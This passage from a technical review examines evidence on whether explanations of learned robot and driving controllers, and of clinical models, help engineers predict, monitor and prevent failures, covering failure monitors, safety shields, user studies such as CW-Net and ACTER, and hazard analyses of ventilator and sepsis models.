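The share of the evidence from each named feature then shows what contributed most to the alarm. In one OpenVLA failure, 32% of the evidence came from the inactivity of features that are normally always active, and 30% came from the decision to close the gripper. No "bowl grasped" feature had been active, which suggested that the policy had closed the gripper too early.

The researchers compared MIND with a similar monitor that uses the raw internal activity. The table shows the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

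| Policy and tasks | MIND | Raw activity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, three sets of simulated tasks | 1.00, 0.89, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.91, 0.92 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot and pressing a bell | 0.58, 0.72 | 0.60, 0.63 |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| π0.5 on a real arm, pot and cup tasks | 0.70, 0.60 | 0.74, 0.61 |

For simulated π0.5, MIND also had a lower false-alarm rate than the monitor using raw activity, 3% against 6%, and caught more failures, 99% against 95%. With 88 successful runs, those false-alarm rates correspond to about three runs and five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The typical MIND alarm came 10 steps after the failure had begun, compared with 25 for the raw activity. An earlier alarm is useful, but both monitors were detecting failures already under way. This version of MIND used a tree-based score, to which the exact split into parts doesn't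 apply.

On the real arm, neither monitor was clearly better than guessing. The operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, which left little of each failure to detect. One variant of MIND caught eight of 11 failures on the pot task with one false alarm in eight successful runs, but the researchers picked it as the best of several after seeing the results.

A language model turns MIND's record into a short diagnosis. For OpenVLA, the diagnosis gave the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases, while a simple rule applied to the same record got 16 right. The model's answers matched the record 85% to 89% of the time, so the errors come mainly from the record, which does not separate some types of failure. If engineers copied these diagnoses into a hazard log, about two-thirds of the entries would have the wrong type of failure. Deleting all the names would not change the alarm.

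### Warning while the robot can still recover

A warning that comes after the robot has dropped a glass is too late to save the glass. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) compared the timing of warnings with a point of no return. They restored saved moments from failed OpenVLA runs in a simulator and let the policy continue four times from each one. The point of no return is the earliest tested moment from which every restart failed, including restarts from later moments. The estimate is rough because they made only four attempts per moment, and another controller might have recovered where OpenVLA did not.

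Over whole runs, a predictor using sparse-autoencoder features had an AUROC of 0.81, and one using raw activity had 0.80. Before the point of no return, the figures were 0.71 and 0.65, with widely overlapping margins of error. The next table shows how the feature-based alarm performs as its threshold rises. A warning is usable if it comes before the point of no return, and the last column gives the median time between the two.

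| Threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures with a usable warning | Steps to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

Even these results may overstate how much the features show about a particular run. OpenVLA's success rate ranged from 12% on one task to 80% on another. The published rates imply that a predictor given only the task would have an AUROC of about 0.70 over all the runs. The camera image usually reveals the task, so much of the early warning may come from recognising a hard task. Comparing failed and successful runs of the same task would show whether the features predict failure beyond task difficulty.

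The same problem affects individual features. Rogers and colleagues looked for features for which nearly all of the 30 runs where the feature was most active had failed. Three of the top four were most active only on the task of putting two coffee pots on a stove, where 88% of runs fail anyway. On average, 30 randomly chosen runs of that task would include about 26 failures, compared with the 29 they found.

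The runs that activated the fourth feature most strongly came from four tasks, and its activity often rose when the arm stalled beside an object. In a task with a microwave, however, it rose when the robot was holding a mug near the open door. Rogers and colleagues therefore treat such features as markers of success or failure rather than causes. A marker can still point an engineer to a scene worth replaying, such as an arm stopped beside a coffee pot.

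### Comparing the stated reason with the planned path

When the explanation is a reasoning trace, a monitor can use its content. Yu and colleagues compare the manoeuvre described in Alpamayo 1.5's text with the path the model plans, and treat a mismatch as a warning. The text doesn't have to be faithful for this to work, because the text and the path are two outputs of the same model, and a mismatch between them can be a warning sign in much the same way as disagreement within an ensemble.

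When the monitor had only the path's coordinates, bends in the road caused many false alarms because they can make a nudge to the left look like a move to the right. Adding the distance from the lane centre improved results with all four AI models that Yu and colleagues used as judges.

They tested the monitors on the 100 outputs with reliable reasons, nine of which had unsafe paths. The best version, with Claude Opus 5.5 as judge, flagged seven of the nine and gave 18 false alarms on the 91 safe paths. A version of SelfOracle flagged three and gave 16 false alarms, while a simple check for anything within two seconds' travel flagged four and gave 33. This is the clearest case here of an explanation improving a warning, although the researchers describe the other two monitors as simple baselines and expect stronger ones to find more.

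People had already removed the outputs with unreliable reasons, which included eight more unsafe paths. A monitor on the road would have to deal with them too. A path can also match a bad reason, as when the model writes that it will overtake into oncoming traffic and then plans to do so. On a separate set of 15 unsafe paths, all with reliable reasons, the best version flagged seven.

Speed is another obstacle. Alpamayo plans ten times a second, but one judge took 3.75 seconds per plan and another took 30.5. The only AI judge that came close took about a tenth of a second, and it gave 38 false alarms on the 91 safe paths. The researchers did not time Opus. With one of the slower judges, they also tried raising an alarm only after it found two mismatches in a row. This raised the share of its alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of real mismatches it caught from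 88% to 60%. All these tests used recorded outputs, so they don't show whether acting on the alarms would prevent crashes.

### Explaining the countermeasure instead of the controller

A shield is a program that blocks actions it calculates to be too risky, whatever the controller's reason for choosing them. Engineers supply a model of the surroundings that gives the probability of each next situation s′ after an action a in situation s. The risk of an accident within h steps is then

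risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′, h − 1)

where the last term assumes that the robot takes the safest available actions afterwards. The shield allows an action if its risk is no higher than a set limit. If every action exceeds the limit, it allows only the safest one.

Shields are often as hard to read as the controllers they guard, because they are huge tables. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) converts these tables into small decision trees. In its example, a robot is four metres from an obstacle and the shield won't let it keep its speed. One tree classifies the situation as critical because the distance is between three and ten metres. The next shows that below five metres only braking is allowed. The last shows that if the robot kept its speed, it would be two metres from the obstacle after one step, and even braking would then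 end in a collision.

For a simulated three-lane motorway, the shield's table had 232,216 entries. The tree that classifies situations had 57 nodes, and the trees for allowed actions averaged about 45 nodes each. A single tree for the whole shield needed 555 nodes. The classification is exact, so it avoids the uncertainty about how closely a surrogate matches a neural network.

Engineers can review the trees before the robot enters service. They might notice, for example, that the five-metre rule doesn't account for a wet floor, and correct the model. The explanation itself doesn't improve the shield's protection, since the shield blocks the same actions with or without the trees. Rieder and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand the trees.

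Like other guards, a shield protects only against dangers that its sensors and its model of the surroundings cover. If the robot has not detected a patient, the tree will still give a clear reason for letting it continue. The trees also do not show why the controller chose an action that the shield blocked. Engineers could log the blocked actions and look for patterns, such as repeated commands to speed up near doorways, but they would still need other evidence to find the cause.

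## Experiments on whether explanations help people predict and prevent robot failures

People carry out hazard analysis, so an explanation is useful only if it changes what they notice or decide. Researchers have tested whether explanations help people predict a robot's next action, spot an unsafe controller, work out why a robot failed, or choose a change that would have prevented the failure. Diagnosis and prevention are closest to a safety engineer's work, but there is more evidence on prediction.

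### Predicting a car's next actions

In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) asked 231 people online to predict what a simulated car would do on a three-lane motorway. Participants watched a one-minute video of the car and then four eight-second clips. After each clip, they chose the car's next actions from five options, such as moving right and speeding up, or keeping its speed and crashing into the car ahead. They then received an explanation of the car's whole policy and made the four predictions again. Each participant's explanation was a decision tree, plain text, simplified text or a short program, and all four formats contained the same information.

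People with the tree made the best predictions. They did significantly better than people with either kind of text, with an estimated advantage of 1.26 over the simplified text. If the researchers counted +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, as they did in their main score, this is a little over half a question out of four. The main score also takes account of how sure people were:

score = Σ (confidence × result) after the explanation − Σ (confidence × result) before it

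Confidence runs from 0.2 to 1. Someone who was moderately confident (0.6) in a wrong answer and then very confident (0.8) in the right one gains 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4. The measure can range from −8 to 8. Trees scored 2.5 higher than the simplified text, and programs scored 1.4 higher than it.

The experiment tested explanations under nearly ideal conditions. The car's policy was a small decision tree, so the explanation was exact. For a neural network, a tree would only approximate the policy. Every group received some explanation, so the experiment compares explanation formats and doesn't show how much people would have improved just by seeing the clips twice.

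### Following a robot's estimates of risk

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares explanations of single decisions (local) with explanations of a whole policy (global). A simulated robot has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker forces some of its actions. The local explanation gives two numbers, the expected future reward and the estimated risk that the robot will break a safety rule. The global explanation is a flowchart of typical situations, with the robot's action in each and the probability of moving to the next. The xSRL method adds the two numbers to the flowchart.

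The 270 participants, in nine groups of 30, answered three questions: what the robot would probably do in a high-risk situation, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They answered once for a robot without protection and once for a robot with a safety patch, which replaces or retrains part of the controller. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Explanation | Unprotected robot | Patched robot |
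|---|---|---|
| Numbers for single moments | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Flowchart | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Flowchart with numbers | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Each figure is based on 270 answers, three from each of 90 people. For the unprotected robot, the flowchart's advantage over the numbers was 33 answers, which is probably a real effect. Adding the numbers to the flowchart gained nothing for the unprotected robot and ten answers for the patched robot, which could easily be due to chance. Shefin and colleagues also report a much larger gain with one type of patch, from 40.2% to 78.9%, but their own average for flowcharts implies that the lower figure should be about 68%.

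These results support the earlier argument that hazard analysis needs explanations that cover many situations rather than one decision. But a flowchart can mislead even people who understand it perfectly, because it often predicts the wrong action. The xSRL flowcharts predicted the robot's action correctly 63% of the time when nobody was attacking the robot, but only 32% to 34% of the time for the patched robots.

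### Reading an explanation correctly

An experiment can also measure how well people read an explanation rather than how well they understand the robot. *Immersive Explainability* (de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues, 2025) put 24 people in a virtual room where a robot drove past five obstacles for three seconds and stopped. Participants then ranked the obstacles by their importance to the robot. In half of the trials, the obstacles had glowing outlines whose thickness showed how strongly the robot's forward speed depended on the distance reading for that obstacle. People ranked the obstacles significantly better with the outlines and reported understanding the robot better.

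The correct ranking, however, came from the same scores that set the thickness of the outlines, so the display in effect contained the answers. The experiment shows that people can read such outlines, which is useful to know about an interface, but it does not show whether they could predict where the robot would go next.

The outlines also leave out information that a hazard analyst would need. The researchers discarded the sign of each score g and rescaled the scores at every moment:

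g* = (|g| − min|g|) / (max|g| − min|g|)

Without the sign, an obstacle that makes the robot slow down looks the same as one that makes it speed up. An engineer studying the hospital delivery robot that accelerates towards patients would see a thick outline round the patient and might find it reassuring. The rescaling also hides how strongly the robot reacts. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 become 0, 0.5 and 1, and so do scores of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. One obstacle always gets the thickest outline, even if the robot is hardly reacting to anything. Because the scores concern only forward speed, an obstacle that makes the robot steer away may have no outline.

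### How the Concept-Wrapper Network works

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest positive result, which comes from a real car. The paper introduced the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), and *Nature* published the work in September 2026. The team came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the robotaxi company Motional, which has an interest in the outcome.

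CW-Net is a concept layer for a planner that developers have already trained. The original planner has two parts:

e = f(x), path = h(e)

Here x is the information about the car's surroundings, e is a summary of it in numbers that nobody can interpret, and h computes the path. The developers insert a module g between the two parts:

c = g(e), path = h′(c)

The module turns the summary into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The final part, h′, has to compute the path from these scores. A screen shows the concepts to the person in the driver's seat while the car is moving.

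According to MIT's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained the module on 130 million driving scenes in which the concepts were labelled. They also trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions, so that adding the explanation would not make the car drive worse. Tomov (2026), who works for Motional and helped to lead the research, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that CW-Net's driving performance differs from that of leading planners by less than 1%.

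Unlike some reasoning traces, CW-Net's concept scores affect the path. But the concept on the screen didn't necessarily cause a particular manoeuvre, because the final part of CW-Net combines many scores and the most prominent one may not be decisive.

### The traffic cone and the cyclist

Motional installed CW-Net on a test vehicle and ran it on a private track with an experienced safety driver. The car used an early, experimental planner with known gaps. Kenny and colleagues describe three cases in which the driver's first account of the car's behaviour was wrong.

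In one of them, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. When the researchers took the cone away, the car still stopped. CW-Net's screen showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle, although there wasn't one. Tomov attributes the phantom vehicle to the planner's training data and writes that the explanation helped the researchers understand, predict and eventually correct the fault.

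Removing the cone was enough to disprove the driver's account, without any explanation from CW-Net. CW-Net did provide a better hypothesis. Without it, the researchers would have had to guess what else on an apparently empty track could make the car stop. Of these studies, this one probably comes closest to showing an explanation leading to a countermeasure, but Tomov doesn't describe the correction or report tests of it.

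In another case, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist. The driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account, but the screen did not show "close to cyclist", and the driver became more careful. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen a path that would have hit the cyclist, and that the car stopped only because a separate emergency braking system intervened at close range.

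The difference greatly affects the hazard analysis. Suppose engineers assume that the planner misses one cyclist in 100 and that the emergency brake fails one time in 1,000 (both figures are invented). If the failures are independent, the car hits one cyclist in 100,000. If the planner actually misses every cyclist, the car hits one in 1,000, although from outside it looks just as safe until the emergency brake fails.

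The case also shows a limit of the display. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it and the car can report which one. Here no concept triggered the braking, because the emergency brake works outside the planner. An ordinary log of which system gave each brake command would also have shown this. The same confusion between a learned policy and its fallback arose in the braking study by Wang and colleagues.

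### Whether the planner or the wrapper missed the cyclist

The concept "close to cyclist" may be absent because the planner's internal summary contains nothing about the cyclist, which is a flaw in the planner. It may also be absent because the added module can't recognise the information about the cyclist in the summary, which is a flaw in the wrapper. In the second case, the wrapper could create the hazard itself, because the final part of the wrapped planner receives only the concept scores.

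Kenny and colleagues give the cyclist concept an F1 score of 0.00. This score combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A score of zero means that the module almost never identified a cyclist correctly, so the concept would have been missing from the screen when the vehicle was beside this cyclist, whether the original planner handled cyclists well or badly. The missing concept gave the driver a reason to ask a question, but only the later analysis of the path answered it.

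The wrapper could still be at fault even if its overall imitation is good, because, as with surrogate trees, a close overall match can hide errors in rare situations. The module could also have failed to learn the concept because too few training scenes contained cyclists. If one scene in 1,000 contained a cyclist (again an invented figure), 130,000 of the 130 million training scenes would contain one. That ought to be plenty, but a module that always answers "no cyclist" would be right 99.9% of the time, and training might not improve it further.

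Engineers could find the fault with two tests. They could run the original planner without the wrapper on the same scene, first with the cyclist and then without, and compare the paths. They could also train a separate classifier to detect cyclists from the planner's internal summary, using a dataset with many more cyclists. The table shows how to interpret the results.

| Original planner's path changes when the cyclist is removed | Classifier finds cyclists in the summary | Likely fault |
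|---|---|---|
| No | No | The planner loses the cyclist before or while forming its summary |
| No | Yes | The final part of the planner ignores the cyclist |
| Yes | Yes | The wrapper has failed to learn the concept |
| Yes | No | The planner may avoid the cyclist as an unnamed obstacle, which the wrapper can't express |

The published accounts suggest that the fault was in the planner rather than its wrapper. MIT reports that the model "wasn't properly configured" to detect the cyclist, and if the planner never received information about cyclists, no wrapper could have recovered it. But the car on the track was using the wrapped planner, so the dangerous path alone does not prove that the original planner would have chosen it. Neither MIT nor Tomov mentions running the original planner on the same scene.

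The location of the fault made no difference to the driver, because the system controlling the car was ignoring the cyclist either way. But the engineers need to know it to decide whether to retrain the planner or the wrapper. If they chose wrongly, they might add a working cyclist label to the screen and leave the planner as dangerous as before.

### What the online studies of CW-Net add

Because a few cases on a track can't show how most people would respond, the 2024 version of the paper included an online study with 120 people. They rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first account of each case. Those who saw CW-Net's concepts gave significantly different ratings from those who did not.

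This measure is narrow. Someone who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" has a good reason to reject the account about the cone, but may still be unable to predict when the car will next stop unnecessarily. Rejecting a wrong cause is useful in a hazard analysis because it keeps engineers from ending their search too early, but they also need to know the right cause and the conditions in which it operates.

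The researchers dropped a fourth case after finding that the concept on the screen was not the real cause of the car's behaviour. People who saw the concept still differed significantly from those who didn't, so the explanation changed their beliefs even though it was wrong. The measure therefore shows that people are willing to revise their account of a car's behaviour, but researchers have to establish separately whether the revised account is better.

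The *Nature* version reports larger online studies based on real driving situations in Las Vegas. According to MIT, explanations significantly improved participants' ability to predict the vehicle's behavior. Predictive ability is a better measure because a prediction can turn out to be wrong. MIT's summary doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the improvement, and a significant effect in a large study can be small.

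### Diagnosing and correcting simulated crashes

Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) tested whether explanations teach people to diagnose and prevent crashes. Their program, ACTER, produces counterfactual explanations of a controller trained by reinforcement learning. It takes the last five actions before a crash and searches for a similar sequence that would have avoided the crash, such as slowing down two steps earlier. It gives priority to sequences that change few actions, change them as late as possible, and still work when the other cars behave differently.

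ACTER worked well as a search tool. The simulated car crashed in 247 of 1,000 motorway drives, and ACTER found an alternative for 89% of the crashes. The best of five simpler methods, which changed one action at a moment when the controller was uncertain, found alternatives for 53%. ACTER's alternatives avoided a crash about 85% of the time when the program varied the traffic.

The researchers then recruited 60 people online and showed each of them ten crashes with explanations. One group saw which action was responsible and what the car should have done instead. The comparison group saw only which action was responsible. Everyone then saw nine new crashes without explanations and, for each, had to identify the responsible action and choose an alternative that would have prevented the crash.

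| | Counterfactuals | Responsible action only |
|---|---|---|
| Found the responsible action | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Corrected the failure | 17.03% | 18.5% |

With 30 people in each group and nine crashes per person, the first row corresponds to 115 correct answers out of 270 in one group and 114 in the other. In the second row, the people who had seen counterfactuals gave 46 correct answers and the others gave 50. Seeing the right correction for ten crashes did not make people better at finding one for the next crash.

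The counterfactual group nevertheless reported significantly more confidence in their understanding of the car (p = 0.034). They also rated their explanations more useful, detailed and actionable. Gajcin and Dusparic call this false confidence worrying, because people may rely on a system they only think they understand.

The evidence for false confidence is weaker than the evidence that accuracy did not improve. The researchers compared the groups on eight ratings, so even if counterfactuals had no effect on any rating, there would be a fair chance of at least one significant result at the usual threshold of 0.05. A strict correction divides that threshold by eight, to about 0.006, and none of the results passes. But all the ratings favoured counterfactuals, and Gajcin and Dusparic cite similar findings by Celar and Byrne from tasks that did not involve robots. The effect is plausible, though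 one experiment with 60 people can't establish how large it is.

The experiment tested whether people could learn a general lesson from individual crashes. Hazard analysis depends on that skill, since engineers have to use the crashes they have seen to anticipate others. But the experiment doesn't show that counterfactuals are useless for diagnosis. Both groups had received explanations before the test, and neither had any during it, whereas an engineer investigating a crash would have the counterfactual on the screen and could replay it in a simulator.

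A correction such as "slow down two steps earlier" also prevents only one crash. To prevent a class of crashes, an engineer has to turn the correction into a rule for the controller, such as a longer following distance above a certain speed, and then test whether the rule causes other problems. None of the participants had to write or test such a rule.

### Recognising the safer controller

Engineers who change a controller need to know whether the change has made it safer. At the end of the xSRL experiment, participants were asked which of two robots was safer, only one of which had a safety patch. On average, 70% of those given numbers for single moments chose correctly, compared with 84% of those given the flowchart and 81% of those given both.

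These figures are probably weak evidence about whether explanations help. The participants had already watched videos in which the unprotected robot failed under attack and the patched one succeeded, so they could have chosen correctly without any explanation. Every group received an explanation, so we can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the videos.

*xSRL* also describes safety as a product of explainability, and here too it is hard to separate the effect of the explanation from that of other factors. Shefin and colleagues used the estimated risk in the flowchart to choose when to attack the robot. Attacking at half of the opportunities reduced the robot's safety by about 72%. They then added a shield that used the same estimates, and the robot withstood the attacks much better. This is a useful way to find and repair weaknesses, but the results came from the risk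 estimates, which a program could have used without a flowchart.

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) examined the same decision more directly in *Assessing Policy Updates*. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls in a small grid while avoiding lava, and corrected its mistakes. A program then offered them a new policy that matched their corrections more closely. Over five rounds, they decided whether to accept each update, knowing it might have made the agent worse.

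The researchers had people watch the old and new policies side by side before deciding whether an update had helped. Some watched them on the grid they had just corrected, others on a random grid, and a third group on the grid where the policies' scores differed most. The third group judged updates significantly better, especially when an update had done harm. Without an informative comparison, people tended to assume that their own corrections had improved the agent.

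This bias would be dangerous after retraining, because a team that has just spent weeks on a fix is likely to believe it worked. The remedy is also easy to apply to a robot. If retraining makes a delivery robot slightly better in 17 corridors and much worse in one, its average performance may rise, but engineers using the comparison would see the corridor where it got worse, which is usually the right one to examine for safety.

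But the program can choose the most informative grid only because it already has both policies' scores on every grid, and engineers who had those scores would not need the demonstration. A demonstration is more useful when the score leaves something out. For instance, a robot might keep the required distance from patients but approach them in a way that makes them step back, and someone would have to watch the robot to notice this.

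### Accuracy compared with trust and confidence

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) compare the widest range of methods in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, although their task did not involve driving. They asked 286 people common-sense questions about imaginary characters, and a virtual agent suggested an answer to each. Seven groups received different kinds of explanation, including decision trees, counterfactuals, similar past cases and scores for the importance of each feature, while an eighth received none. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves.

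In the main part of the experiment, the agent gave wrong advice on five of 14 questions, with an explanation that supported the wrong answer. The type of explanation did not significantly affect how many questions people answered correctly, how often they followed wrong advice, or how much they trusted the agent. Each group had only about 36 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

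People did differ in how explainable they found the agent, but their ratings were much more closely correlated with trust (0.56) than with the number of correct answers they gave (0.15). Squaring these correlations shows that the ratings shared about 31% of their variation with trust and 2% with accuracy. A developer who asked people how well they understood a system would therefore get a fair idea of how much they trusted it, but almost no idea of how well they performed with it.

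The experiments on cars and robots show similar gaps between what people could do and how they felt.

| Experiment | Accuracy | Trust, confidence and preference |
|---|---|---|
| Tambwekar and Gombolay | Trees led to better predictions than text | People rated simplified text as more useful than trees, and trust did not differ |
| Shefin and colleagues | Numbers for single moments led to the fewest correct answers | People with these numbers reported high confidence most often |
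| de Heuvel and colleagues | Outlines improved rankings, judged against the outlines' own scores | People felt that they understood the robot better |
| Gajcin and Dusparic | Counterfactuals made no difference | Counterfactuals raised confidence |
| Silva and colleagues | No significant difference between methods | No significant difference in trust |
| Solomon and colleagues | The most telling comparison improved judgements of updates | Trust matched the agent's ability more closely |

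In the xSRL experiment, high confidence was most common with the least effective explanation, averaging 61% across the three groups, compared with 50% for the flowchart and 54% for the flowchart with numbers. The groups were small and the differences may be due to chance, but the figures provide no evidence that people knew when their explanation was ineffective.

Chance events can also shift attitudes. Tambwekar and Gombolay first showed participants a video of the car either reaching a finishing line or crashing, with the same policy driving in both cases. People who saw the car succeed viewed it more favourably but predicted its behaviour no better. Watching a robot complete a few dozen smooth runs could affect an engineer in the same way.

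People's preferences are therefore poor evidence that an explanation improves safety. Tambwekar and Gombolay's results suggest that developers who chose the format people liked best would pick the simplified text and lose accuracy. In a hazard analysis, misplaced confidence also makes engineers more likely to skip the test that would have exposed a wrong cause.

### From laypeople and safety drivers to safety engineers

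Nearly all the participants in these experiments were laypeople, so the results may in some respects understate what engineers could do. In the motorway experiment, only 46 of the 231 participants had any computer science experience, and text compared less favourably with trees and programs among those with more of it. Engineers are used to reading fault trees, so they might gain more from a decision tree than the average participant did. Gajcin and Dusparic also suspect that their task was too complex for non-experts, and they leave testing with experts to later work. However, expertise doesn't guarantee a benefit. Tambwekar and Gombolay cite a study in which more explainable methods hampered neurologists' decisions.

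In other respects the experiments may overstate the benefit. Laypeople who see a few short clips have little other information, so almost any accurate information will help them. A safety engineer has logs, test results and usually a simulator. A fair test would compare engineers who have all of these with engineers who also have an explanation. In the cyclist case, CW-Net corrected the driver's account, but an engineer reading the brake log could have found the same fault.

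The results for safety drivers mainly suggest hypotheses about engineers. Drivers have to decide within seconds whether to take over, and a driver who becomes more careful near cyclists has already benefited from the explanation. An engineer who learns of the same missing concept must still work out which cyclists the planner misses and in what conditions, and then change the planner, the emergency brake or the places where the car may drive.

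A more basic difference from hazard analysis is that researchers gave participants a situation and asked about it, whereas engineers have to think of the situation themselves. Every test crash in the ACTER experiment was also real, so the results could not show whether explanations make people suspect hazards that do not exist.

None of these experiments had safety engineers carry out a hazard analysis with and without explanations. Researchers could run such a trial in a simulator by building known faults into a learned controller and giving every team the same logs and test tools. Half of the teams, chosen at random, would also receive explanations. The researchers would count the real and false hazards each team listed, then apply each team's countermeasures and measure how many failures remained.

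The main difficulty is finding enough engineers. Suppose that teams without explanations find half of the faults, that explanations raise this to 65%, and that teams' results have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Researchers would then need about 17 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With three engineers to a team, that is about 100 people trained in safety analysis. The Luxembourg researchers who built SAFE have pointed out that few such people also know neural networks.

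## Case studies and experiments in health care

Safety engineers have worked with doctors on several learned models in health care and published analyses that record how they found each hazard. None compares a team that had explanations with one that did not, but the order of events shows whether an explanation could have contributed to finding the hazard. Researchers have also run experiments on whether explanations help doctors reject dangerous advice.

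### Systems that advise and systems that move

Most of this evidence comes from software that recommends treatment but does not control any moving equipment. A bad recommendation injures a patient only if someone acts on it, whereas a robot's movement can injure the patient directly.

| System | Output | What protects the patient from a bad output |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator network | A prediction of whether the patient can soon breathe unaided | A doctor decides whether to remove the breathing tube |
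| Sepsis policies | Doses of two treatments | A doctor sets the dose and a nurse gives it |
| MammoBot | Movements of two arms that hold the patient | Interlocks, force control and stop commands |
| SRT-H | Movements of surgical instruments | In an operation, a surgeon would have to step in |

The hazard analysis methods used for systems that advise doctors need few changes for robots, since "too late" can describe a drug dose or the movement of a robot arm. Some remedies also apply to both, such as penalising abrupt changes during training. It is harder to rely on a doctor's decision as a safeguard with robots, because there may be less time to make it. Doctors in one prescribing experiment took about 80 seconds per case, while a surgeon who sees an instrument heading for the wrong duct may have one second. Explanations are also harder to judge when the inputs are pixels instead of clinical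 measurements.

### Weaning patients from a ventilator

A ventilator pushes air through a tube into the windpipe of a patient who can't breathe unaided. Doctors who remove the tube too early may have to put it back urgently, but waiting too long puts the patient at risk of complications such as pneumonia. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022), Jia, McDermid and colleagues from the University of York and a hospital in Bradford trained a convolutional network using MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. The network used 25 items from a patient's record to predict whether the patient would be ready to have the tube removed within the next hour.

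The network had an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree. The readable models were clearly worse even with only 25 inputs, which supports the case for using an opaque one. However, two other opaque models, an ordinary neural network (0.784) and a random forest (0.748), did worse than logistic regression, so opacity alone does not explain the gain.

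The team used three explanation methods. Influence functions estimate how each training example affected one prediction:

influence(z) = −∇L(z*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, z* is the patient whose prediction is being examined, ∇L is the gradient of the network's error with respect to its parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. A positive result means giving z more weight in training would make the prediction for z* worse.

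Jia and colleagues wanted to know whether to train on patients who had needed the breathing tube again within 48 hours. Doctors may have removed the tube too early in these cases, so the network could learn to repeat the mistake. The team trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. The network trained with them wrongly predicted that this patient was ready to have the tube removed. Three of the 15 most harmful training examples came from patients who had needed the tube again, and among the most influential examples from this group, more were harmful than helpful. The team therefore left the group out of the training data.

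The decision is sensible, but the explanation added only modest support, because the suspicion came from medical literature and the test covered one patient. Three out of 15 is striking only if such patients were rare in the training data, and the paper doesn't give their share. Such patients are also the most important ones to test the finished network on, because they show whether it would repeat a premature removal. Jia and colleagues report no separate results for them.

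DeepLIFT, an attribution method, compares each neuron's activity with its activity for a reference input. Its scores, averaged over the whole dataset, were highest for the patient's level of sedation, followed by the oxygen content of the supplied air, the ventilator's mode and two pressure readings. Age, gender and ethnicity scored near zero. Clinicians found the ranking sensible, and several of the top items appear in a published checklist for weaning patients off ventilators.

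The team also generated counterfactuals for a 78-year-old woman who the network predicted would still need the ventilator. An output above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue.

| | Actual record | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure held in the lungs between breaths | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Trial of breathing with little or no help | No result | Passed | Passed | Passed |
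| Ventilator mode | Original | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Other items changed | – | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Network's output | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

Jia and colleagues take the minimum of five changes as a sign of robustness for this patient. That interpretation is generous because they did not test whether the three changes common to every version would have been enough alone.

The counterfactuals may point to a hazard that the paper does not discuss. Staff usually run a breathing trial and change the ventilator's mode when they already think a patient is nearly ready to come off it. The network's prediction may therefore reflect a decision that doctors have begun to make. If so, its advice would come too late for the patients who would benefit most from it, those whom busy staff have overlooked. Engineers could check this by changing only the trial result and the mode in many patients'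 data and counting how often the prediction flips.

### Where the explanations entered the safety argument

The ventilator team's safety argument starts from the claim that the network meets its safety requirement, which is to predict readiness in time. The argument then breaks this claim down by stage of development. The influence functions support the choice of training data, the DeepLIFT ranking supports the claim that the network relies on clinically valid factors, and the counterfactuals support robustness. Test results support the claims about performance. The team left the claims about data quality and correct software for later work, and marked the robustness claim as unfinished because one patient is not enough to support it.

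Jia and colleagues judge explanations valuable but insufficient, for several reasons. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how good an explanation is, and an explanation added to an opaque model can't be completely faithful to it. An explanation also describes what a model does without showing that the model is right to do it, so clinicians have to judge that themselves. Clinical trials will often be necessary too. These reasons are sound, and the results show another limitation, which is that none of the three explanations measures how often the network would recommend removing a tube too early.

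### A sudden change in a sepsis drug

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it partly with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) analysed a published policy that recommends doses of both.

Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant mapped the steps from diagnosis to injection. They then applied SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer systems, whose guidewords include "omission", "late" and "incorrect". Under "incorrect", they considered a sudden change between two consecutive doses. Doctors change vasopressor doses gradually because the body clears the most common vasopressor within minutes. A sharp drop can cause dangerously low blood pressure, and a sharp rise can disturb the heart's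 rhythm.

The team listed 19 possible causes of a sudden change. Only five, such as missing inputs or a badly chosen training objective, concerned the policy's development. The others included a kinked line, a nurse's calculation error and test results from the wrong patient.

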